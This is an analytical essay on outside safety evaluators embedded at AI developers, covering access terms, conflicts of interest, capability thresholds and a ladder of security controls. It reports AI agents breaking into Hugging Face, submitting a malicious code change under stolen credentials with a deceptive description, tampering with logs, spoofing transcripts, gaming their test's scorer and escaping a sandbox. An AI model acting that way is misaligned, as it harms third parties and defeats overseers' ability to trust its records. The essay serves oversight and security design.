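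Until recently, companies mostly brought in outside evaluators after training, shortly before a public launch. By then, staff may have been using the model for months. An embedded evaluator can read the monitoring records from that period, which show how the model behaved during real work, when there were fewer signs that it was being tested.

METR needed inside access to investigate how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Counting recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. That change is small compared with the uncertainty, but nobody could have calculated it from public models alone. Anthropic redacted some of the findings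 that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so readers can't fully check those conclusions.

Evaluators can only ask for records they know exist, so talking with staff helps. Employees "tell you what you're missing", said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in an NPR story that Boise State Public Radio carried.

### The on-site investigation of the Hugging Face breach

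After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate what the agents had done and why. The three outside researchers spent six days there, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice to look at more data and run more experiments.

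The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident. In that week, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they were not supposed to have. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours in total. That allows about seven seconds per message, with no time left for the agents' transcripts.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. They acknowledged in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses often missed key details, or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

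The AI analysts could also be too lenient. One of the agents under investigation had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless description, and the analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Most of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. The investigators had no specific evidence that the analysts were understating the behaviour on purpose. Still, it would be safer to have another company's model repeat some of the analysis and people compare a random sample of summaries with the original transcripts. If they check 60 summaries and find no serious omissions, the true rate is probably below 5%.

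Some of the records were false as well. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored their test, including by trying to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. A remote evaluator with only transcripts may have no way to notice this. An evaluator inside the company can compare the transcripts with server and network records that the agents couldn't edit, if the company grants access to those too.

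The investigators also could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could still reconstruct much of what the agents did, but they couldn't change the main model's instructions and see whether it would do the same again. Such an experiment would help answer the questions METR had raised the week after OpenAI disclosed the breach. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst of them to find the underlying "motives" and how training and deployment had produced them. METR said that independent researchers should ideally carry out the investigations, or at least review them.

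From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also sent one researcher each to review OpenAI's internal monitoring. They could read internal code and documentation and question some technical staff, and they found several weaknesses. Reading a monitor's code reveals gaps more efficiently than testing actions one by one from outside. Such a narrow review is also probably better suited to a short stay than an investigation of an agent swarm is.

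### How working inside changes security

Working on site solves some of the security problems of remote access. OpenAI's staff accompanied the two monitoring reviewers, who used company devices that "never left the premises", according to CNA. No one could steal such a device from an evaluator's home, and the company could record every file the evaluators opened.

But an embedded evaluator sees far more. A remote tester with a helpful-only model learns what the model can do, while someone inside may also learn how the company trained it, which methods failed and what the company plans to build next. The evaluator will remember some of this after the evaluation ends, and AI companies worry that evaluators will take it to rivals. In Hurel and colleagues' terms, embedding makes theft of the weights less likely but makes capability reconstruction easier.

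Anthropic limits the risk of leaks by withholding some information from METR's embedded team, including the architecture of its models. According to Clubic, the company is concerned because the evaluators may also work for other firms, but says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's staff on other projects with Anthropic can't see the embedded team's work.

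METR had a system for this kind of separation before the embedded work began. METR (2026) assigns sensitive information to six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". The drawback of this separation is that fewer colleagues can check the embedded team's reasoning, so METR may miss mistakes it would normally catch in review.

When evaluators work on company devices, their draft findings and interview notes are stored on the developer's computers. An administrator could read a criticism before the evaluator has finished checking it, or find out which employee raised a concern. The agreement should therefore give evaluators storage that can stay on the company's premises but that the company cannot open. Interviews need similar protection, which is easier to arrange in a private room than on a video call over the company's network.

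### The September pledges and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for every frontier AI company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check whether a company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would too.

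The phrase "employee-like" is vague because employees of the same company have different permissions. A recruiter and a researcher who trains models are both employees, but only the researcher's access would help an evaluator much.

On 29 September both companies and four others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". A company could probably satisfy that with a short review by an auditor who never gets an account on its systems, so it could keep the accord without keeping the September pledges.

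### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic named its first partner on 18 September. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will evaluate and attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises embedded evaluators access "comparable to an employee's", which would let them follow training and deployment decisions. It also says that many details are still being worked out and that no standards exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

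METR's arrangement is further along. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

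Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions. The third tier adds employee-like access, and only METR is in it. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture therefore did not yet have in mid-October what the September announcement described.

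Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it calls embedded assessors. It says they get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

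Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. It has divided the question into four claims that it can test separately: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The division is useful because the claims need different evidence. For example, training records bear on the first, but the third requires records of what models did in OpenAI's own work.

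METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to let METR assess its monitoring, but the two sides have not settled the scope.

Transluce will check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks it looks much like contracting. It may well make the models safer, but the public should not expect it to be an independent check on OpenAI.

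The table sets these terms beside Anthropic's, mostly as thezvi, UA.News, Mother Jones and CNA relay them from the announcements.

| Evaluator | Question | Access | Duration | Who selects staff and information | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | Could models covertly subvert their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training code and data, monitoring records, researchers | Four months | OpenAI selects staff, though Apollo can suggest names, and may withhold information over security, intellectual property or feasibility | Two reports, with possible redactions |
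| METR at OpenAI | How did models misbehave in the largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Not stated | OpenAI and METR agree on access, and METR sets priorities within it | Terms not stated |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Are the alignment tests good enough, and what do they miss? | Selected models, tests and results, safety documents, researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | OpenAI approves models, documents and researchers in advance | Nothing about internal-only models |
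| Goodfire at OpenAI | What goes wrong inside models during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not stated | Not stated | Findings as the work progresses |
| METR at Anthropic | How risky are the models and the company's practices? | Roughly that of internal risk teams | No end date stated | Staff may share anything outside the excluded categories | METR decides, subject to narrow redactions |
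| Faculty at Anthropic | What can the models do, are they aligned, and do the safeguards work? | Comparable to an employee's in the plan, more limited so far | Investment planned over five years | Still undecided | Still undecided |

OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. As with redactions, this promise is hard to check, because Apollo would have to judge why OpenAI withheld a document that Apollo has never seen.

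### METR's proposal for alignment assessments

METR published its own proposal on 14 October, a day before Anthropic's announcement. The proposal is for a broad survey of misalignment to establish the worst that a developer's AI agents might plausibly do. Evaluators running experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of "an employee studying similar questions". Mother Jones reports that this includes training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The proposal goes further than the AL3 access level, which covers a model's internals and documentation but not the company's codebase or private interviews.

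METR's wording is more precise than "employee-like" because it compares the evaluator with someone doing the same kind of work. Evaluators can also use it as a simple check when a company refuses to share a file, by asking whether the internal researcher who studies the same question has that file. If so, the company should have to explain why the evaluator cannot see it.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment of its training run is "less expansive" than the proposal. The largest run is a sensible place to start, because it may produce new abilities and new ways of misbehaving at the same time. METR can also choose its own searches and experiments within the run. But an assessment confined to one run would miss any misbehaviour that appears only in a smaller run or in internal use. thezvi adds that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

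Anthropic's terms are closer to the proposal. The main gap is access to details of the model's architecture. An evaluator can study whether a model deceives its users without those details, but might need them to judge whether a new design will make the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Von Arx says that the assessments are very narrow in scope, that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, the messaging tool where staff discuss their work. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's primary function. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that in many cases the company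 also approves each member of the research teams.

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also see the programme as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR in a statement that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their importance to the safety claims in question.

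Security is a good reason for some of these limits. Slack contains private messages and unreleased plans that have nothing to do with a safety assessment, and a leak could do a lot of damage. A short pilot also lets both sides find problems before they commit to more. But the critics are right that the access is not employee-like. Anthropic has many of the same secrets to protect and still lets METR's team work with most of its staff.

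How much the limits matter depends on what the evaluator is trying to find out. Transluce can probably find gaps in a set of tests without reading anyone's messages, but an evaluator who wants to know whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments would need to hear from people the company did not choose.

Suppose 5 of 200 employees know that a team skipped a required safety check, and OpenAI approves 20 of the 200 for interviews. If OpenAI chooses the 20 without regard to the skipped check, the chance that at least one of them knows about it is about 41%. If the evaluator can interview another 20 at random, the chance rises to about 68%. If managers leave out people likely to complain, OpenAI's 20 could be much less likely to include someone who knows, but the evaluator's 20 would still have about a 41% chance of including one. Letting evaluators pick half of their interviewees would therefore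 be valuable, and it would not require access to Slack.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture has a different problem, because its consultants could lose sales if Claude were reported to be unsafe. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help other firms adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the letter opposing the use of evaluators that have other significant business with the developer.

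Anthropic says that Accenture will bring to the tests its knowledge of how companies use AI in practice. It justifies paying Accenture directly by citing the "importance and urgency" of the work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture is also to do similar work for other AI developers.

These are good reasons to want Accenture's help, but they don't make Accenture independent. In October Anthropic said that evaluators of frontier models need expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence from the company. Accenture seems to fail the last condition. Its work would be most convincing where another evaluator can repeat it, such as a test of whether safeguards block a fixed set of attacks. It would be least convincing as a general judgement that Anthropic acts responsibly.

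The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others doubt METR's independence because it has connections to people who work for or have invested in Anthropic. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it, and it planned to use its own money for the work at Anthropic. This answers the objection about payment, but personal ties could still influence its judgement. An evaluator can disclose such ties in its report, and a developer can bring in a second evaluator that doesn't share them.

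## Tightening controls as models become more capable

An access agreement that is strict enough for one model may be too loose for a more capable one. METR's arrangement at Anthropic has no stated end date, so METR staff may still have the same laptops and permissions several models from now. By then the models could do far more damage, either if people misused them or if they acted on their own.

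### What grows with capability

A leaked or misused variant of a more capable model can do more harm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber capability. The model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A thief needs some skill to use a weaker model's advice, but would need much less to misuse a helpful-only version of a Critical model, so more people could do it.

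A more capable model is also better at getting out of its test environment. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, the model broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. A model that can do this isn't necessarily inclined to. When OpenAI placed decoy targets around some very hard cyber tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But AISI saw Astra attack out-of-scope software in a different simulation, so evaluators should plan containment around what a model can do rather than what it seems inclined to do. Vetting the testers doesn't reduce this risk, because a model can escape without anyone misbehaving.

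Outside testing also matters more as models become more capable, because a wrong conclusion about a dangerous model does more harm. Charnock and colleagues suggest their deepest access level, AL3, for the largest jumps in capability. Newer models recognise tests more often, so shallow testing is less informative.

More capable models could do more harm and might escape, which is a reason to tighten access, but they also need more testing. Developers can partly tighten security while giving evaluators more access, because security depends on where and how evaluators work as well as on what they can see.

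### An expected-loss example

Suppose a developer gives a helpful-only model to four evaluators. Each has a 0.5% chance of a compromise during the test, meaning a theft, leak or misuse that gives an attacker the model's full abilities. The chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.995^4, or about 2%. If a compromise would cause 100 units of harm, the expected loss is about 2 units.

The developer's next model could do ten times as much harm, so keeping the same four evaluators and the same controls would raise the expected loss from 2 units to about 20. To keep the loss at 2 units, the developer has to reduce the total chance of a compromise to about 0.2%, or about 0.05% for each evaluator. Dropping three evaluators and leaving the fourth at 0.5% would not be enough, because the expected loss would still be 5 units.

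| Arrangement | Chance of at least one compromise | Harm if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, four evaluators at 0.5% | 2% | 100 | 2 |
| Newer model, four evaluators at 0.5% | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Newer model, one evaluator at 0.5% | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 |
| Newer model, two evaluators at 0.1% | 0.2% | 1,000 | 2 |
| Newer model, four evaluators at 0.05% | 0.2% | 1,000 | 2 |

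The calculation assumes that the evaluators are equally secure, that their compromises are independent, and that a second compromise adds no harm to the first. It also assumes that each evaluator's chance of a compromise stays at 0.5% from one model to the next. This is probably the least realistic assumption, because a more valuable model attracts more and better attackers. If that doubles the chance to 1%, the developer needs a twentyfold improvement to get back to 0.05%.

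The assumption of independence fails when evaluators share infrastructure. If all four evaluators reach the model through one server, and that server has a 0.2% chance of being compromised, that risk alone uses up the whole allowance, even if the evaluators themselves are perfectly secure. A shared login service or cloud provider creates the same problem.

Nobody can measure chances this small directly. An evaluator would need about 600 tests without a compromise to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.5%, and about 6,000 to show that it is below 0.05%. The figures are useful for comparing arrangements, but no evaluator could prove that it meets the lower target.

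The calculation also leaves out the benefit of testing. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the newer model has a hidden flaw as harmful as a compromise. Each evaluator has a 40% chance of finding it, and the developer fixes whatever they find. Four evaluators would all miss the flaw about 13% of the time, and one evaluator would miss it 60% of the time. Cutting from four evaluators to one lowers the chance of a compromise from 2% to 0.5%, but raises the chance of releasing the model with the flaw from about 0.6% to 3%. The combined risk rises from about 2.6% to 3.5%.

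If the flaw were less likely than about 3%, cutting to one evaluator would be safer. Evaluators who use similar methods also tend to miss the same flaws, so the fourth evaluator usually adds less than this example implies. Making each evaluator more secure avoids the trade-off, though it costs more.

### Thresholds that could trigger tighter controls

Developers already use capability thresholds to decide how to protect and release their models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, "High" and "Critical". According to OpenAI's summary of the 2025 revision, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could create unprecedented new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

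An outside test before release happens during development, so the rule for Critical models should cover it. But the 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It began moving work on the model into isolated environments with restricted networks and tools, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also promised to give outside testing partners "recommended security controls" for higher-risk evaluations. Recommended controls are weaker than required ones, although OpenAI could make following them a condition of access.

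OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, 25 days after it first tightened its controls. It was right to tighten them when it only suspected the model had reached that level. Outside tests may supply some of the evidence for a rating, so evaluators need the stricter controls before anyone knows whether the model has crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company varies its internal controls by model. For models at least as capable as Sol, it monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it monitors all use with tools. It applies its strictest security to Astra, its specialised cyber models and all other cyber work. Outside evaluators could vary their controls in the same way.

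Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are based on how much a model could help an attacker, and its CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. A developer that waited for CB-2 before protecting a helpful-only version would therefore act too late. Anthropic uses these thresholds for its own decisions, but its requirements for outside cyber evaluators came from the summer's incidents.

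*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), published by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by which attackers a developer could probably keep from stealing a model. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. SL3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, SL4 the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, and SL5 their highest-priority operations. A contract that uses these levels should name the edition, since the definitions may change.

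RAND's levels are a good standard for an evaluator that holds a copy of the weights, but they are less useful for remote access. A developer could store its weights at SL4 while an evaluator uses the helpful-only version from a poorly protected laptop. An attacker who took over that laptop could misuse the model without stealing any weights.

| Threshold | Who has to act | What it means for an outside evaluator |
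|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High | OpenAI, before deployment | Nothing directly |
| OpenAI's Critical | OpenAI, during development as well | Recommended controls, in Astra's case |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Anthropic, in its own safeguards and security | Nothing directly |
| RAND's SL1 to SL5 | Nobody, unless a company or contract adopts them | A possible standard for storing weights |

A company's policy cannot bind another organisation, so the access agreement has to state what the evaluator must do when a model reaches a threshold. It should specify which controls apply at each rating and what happens if the rating changes during a test. If the rating rises on day 8 of a 20-day test, the test should pause until the new controls are ready and then resume with 12 days left, so that the evaluator doesn't lose testing time because the model turned out to be more dangerous.

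OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) groups the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal deployment to external deployment. An outside test of a helpful-only model does not fit neatly into any stage, because the model has left the research team but lacks the protections of a public product. On 30 November, OpenAI also proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). It makes sense to have safeguards for outside testing ready before each threshold too, since a secure room can take months to build.

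### Vetted defenders and evaluators

OpenAI already varies access by capability for people who defend computer networks. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organisations. When it later expanded the programme, it added tiers and gave the highest tier a specialised model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. Approved defenders met fewer refusals from classifiers, but OpenAI still restricted requests that could enable real harm.

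In August OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced cyber requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, which removes the separate filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and made available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Almost all of Sol's refusals of these requests evidently came from its training, so an evaluator given Sol without the filters would have learned little about its cyber ability.

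However, the permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, scored below Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributes the lower score to the model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber would therefore be an imperfect substitute for a helpful-only version of Sol.

OpenAI was more restrictive with Astra. It at first limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and planned to add Daybreak Blue customers later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). By the end of November, OpenAI's help page listed reduced refusals for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in both the Blue and Red tiers. For GPT-6 Astra, Blue included reduced refusals only if the organisation also had approval for Red. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, reduced refusals were available only under Red. GPT-6 Cyber required separate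 approval, a verified security setup and a list of permitted network addresses.

Eligibility also became stricter. In August OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals as well as organisations, but by the end of November individuals could no longer apply for Red.

Vetted defenders and evaluators need different things from a model. Defenders want help protecting systems that they own or have permission to test, and Daybreak restricts them to that work. They do not need to know which safeguards remain, as long as the model is useful. Evaluators need to know exactly which safeguards are on, often need the model before release, and may have to ask for things no defender would want. They also need to be independent of the developer and to report what they find. Daybreak does not remove all refusals or safeguards. It also does not cover evaluations outside cybersecurity, such as those in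 biology, a limit that Hurel and colleagues point out in Trusted Access for Cyber.

OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, Fortune (2026) reports, so it has a commercial reason to give defenders wider access but no similar reason to give it to evaluators. Its list of approved defenders can still help an evaluator argue for access. If 50 customers have a permissive cyber model and each has a 0.5% chance of a compromise, the chance of at least one compromise is about 22.2%. Adding one equally secure evaluator with the same model raises it to about 22.6%. A developer that refuses on security grounds would have to explain why the evaluator is much riskier than its customers.

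### A ladder of controls

The suggested ladder below combines these thresholds with OpenAI's internal controls and access tiers, and with security practices that evaluators and developers have adopted or proposed. It does not describe any one company's rules.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Below High | High, or the developer can't rule it out | Critical, or the developer can't rule it out | Critical, and the model has defeated controls like those in step 3 |
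| Typical depth of access | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 if release depends on the result | AL3 |
| Vetting | Identity and conflicts of interest | Also the evaluator's security | Also background checks on each person | Also government clearance for classified work |
| Place | Evaluator's offices | Evaluator's offices, on managed devices | A secure room at a developer, government site or shared facility | A secure room with the model on isolated machines |
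| Network for agents | Sealed sandbox by default | Sealed sandbox, with approved software copied inside | Two independent barriers | No outside connection, and people check all results before they leave |
| Monitoring | Account records, and live alarms for agents | Also a comparison of all activity with the test plan | Also a person on duty at all hours who can stop a run | Also a separate monitoring team |
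| Evaluators with the least-restricted variant | As many as the developer can support | Around four | Two or three | One or two, at least one not chosen by the developer |
| Who may approve exceptions | The developer's testing lead | Its heads of safety and security together | A senior safety committee, in writing | The board's safety committee, after outside review |

As models become more capable, fewer evaluators get access, but their access is deeper. This follows from the expected-loss example, in which two evaluators who each have a 0.1% chance of causing the loss create no more expected loss than four who each have a 0.05% chance. Some evaluators should always have access, because a missed flaw matters most in the most dangerous models.

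A developer should choose the step based on which variant of the model it is sharing. A helpful-only version of a Critical model belongs on step 3, but an evaluator who tests only the release version, with its safeguards on, could often work under step 1.

A model may also be on different steps for different abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. Suppose a model is Critical in cybersecurity but below High in biology. A biology evaluator with a fully unrestricted version would still need step 3, because someone who stole the evaluator's account could use it to plan a cyberattack. If the developer leaves the cyber classifiers on and they resist strong attacks, step 2 may be enough.

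For monitoring at step 3, OpenAI's internal rule is a useful starting point but probably too slow. When a monitor raises a highest-priority alert, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that takes ten actions a minute could take 300 in that time. Evaluators should pause the run as soon as they get such an alert and investigate afterwards, because they lose only some testing time by pausing.

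Exceptions need approval from someone who does not benefit from them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The leaders may be under pressure to meet a release date, so on step 4 an outsider reviews the request and the board's committee then decides whether to grant the exception.

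Every exception should have an end date and a specified replacement for the control it waives. For example, a committee might let an evaluator use its own analysis software on step 3 for two weeks, on a machine that gets deleted afterwards.

### The cost to small evaluators

Small evaluators could not afford step 4 by themselves, and many would struggle with step 3. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 staff working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A five-person organisation would have almost nobody left to do the testing. Monitoring also uses computing power, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors, though this varies a lot between tasks. At that rate, monitoring a test that uses $200,000 of computing would add about $40,000.

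If only rich organisations can test the most capable models, developers will lose access to specialists. The remaining evaluators may also be large firms with other business ties to the developers, as Accenture has with Anthropic.

Several evaluators could share a secure facility. If a site cost $3 million a year to run, one small evaluator could not afford it, but ten could contribute $300,000 each, or a fund supported by developers could pay. The facility would concentrate the risk in one place, so it would have to be more secure than its users' own offices. But even if it had the same 0.5% chance of compromise as each of four offices it replaced, the chance of any compromise would fall from about 2% to 0.5%. Each evaluator would still need separate storage and accounts, so that one careless user could not expose the others' work.

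A government-run site could add classified expertise and round-the-clock security. But the summer's incident at UK AISI shows that a government evaluator can also get containment wrong, and the American centre's small budget would not cover much. The host government should not be able to edit the findings of independent evaluators who use the site.

Developers can also provide the room. OpenAI says its protocols for embedded assessors include a secure on-site environment. This is probably the quickest option, since the developer already has the equipment and guards, but it makes the evaluator more dependent on the developer.

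A small evaluator may not need direct access to the model. A group of virologists could write the questions and grade the answers, while an evaluator with stronger security runs the questions on the helpful-only version. The virologists would still have to see some hazardous answers, but they would read them in a reading room rather than on their own computers. This works well for fixed questions but poorly for open-ended exploration, where the expert's next question depends on the last answer.

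Hurel and colleagues recommend a mandatory assessment of an evaluator's security before the evaluator gets access. If every developer runs its own assessment, a small evaluator might have to fill in five versions of the same paperwork. One assessment that all developers accept would save time, with extra checks only for steps 3 and 4. OpenAI has said that outside assessment needs continued investment in security for sensitive access. Developers who want more evaluators could pay for these assessments.

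### When a developer cites security to avoid scrutiny

A developer that fears a bad result could refuse access and give security as the reason. As with redactions, the evaluator often can't check whether that is true. Hurel and colleagues cite a warning that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research".

Some refusals of access will be justified. When OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra, it also stopped many of its own researchers, and on 18 August a significant number of its training and evaluation workloads were still on hold. An outside evaluator who had to wait for access that month would have had little reason to suspect bad faith. A refusal is much less convincing if the developer's own staff, contractors or customers are using a similar variant under weaker controls.

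Developers should therefore explain each refusal in writing. A useful letter would name the variant, the threat and the missing control, and state what the evaluator could do to meet the requirement. For example, a developer could write "Your laptops allow unapproved software, and we will grant access once you replace them or use our secure room" instead of citing only "security reasons". The letter should also list anyone outside the company who already has the same variant.

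If the evaluator disagrees, the evaluator and the developer could take the dispute to an independent reviewer who understands security and is allowed to see both sides' confidential material. The reviewer would need to decide within about five working days, because a dispute that outlasts the pre-release testing period amounts to a refusal. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors cover oversight and dispute resolution. A similar process for ordinary remote tests would help most if the developer could not choose the reviewer on its own.

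Reviewers can be wrong, and a developer may still refuse a test after they rule for the evaluator. If it does, the agreement should let the evaluator make the refusal public. The developer also should not benefit from the missing test. If nobody outside the company could check whether a model is below a threshold, the developer should apply the controls for a model above it. OpenAI applied similar reasoning to its own evidence when it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. Under such a rule, refusing a test would usually mean a slower or more restricted release, so a developer with a safe model would have a good reason to allow the test.

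### When controls can be relaxed

Controls should loosen when a leak would no longer give attackers much they don't already have. The clearest case is when a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, since anyone can then remove its refusals. Suppose the open model already gives an attacker 90% of the help that the restricted variant would. A leak would then add only a tenth of the original harm, so an evaluator with a 0.5% chance of being compromised would create the same expected harm as one with a 0.05% chance did before the release.

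"Comparable" must mean similarly capable at the dangerous task with safeguards removed. A public chatbot with similar scores on general benchmarks does not count if its safeguards still stop most attackers. Evaluators could test this by running the same dangerous-capability tasks on both models. A difference of a few points would support moving down a step, but a model that solves the hardest tasks when the open model solves none should stay at its current step.

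The right time also depends on the type of risk. Cyber risks may fall as defenders use new models to find and fix flaws, though many organisations are slow to install the fixes. A recipe for a biological weapon remains dangerous even after newer models come out.

Once a similar model has been published, evaluators can reduce vetting and allow work from ordinary offices. They should still keep the sealed network, because the tested model is just as able to escape from a sandbox or attack a third party's server as it was before. Some training details may also remain commercially sensitive after the model is no longer unusually dangerous.

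Developers tend to forget to remove controls that nobody complains about, so they should schedule a review of each control above step 1, perhaps every six months. They can move down one step at a time, and move back up if evaluators find a new ability or a better way to elicit an old one.

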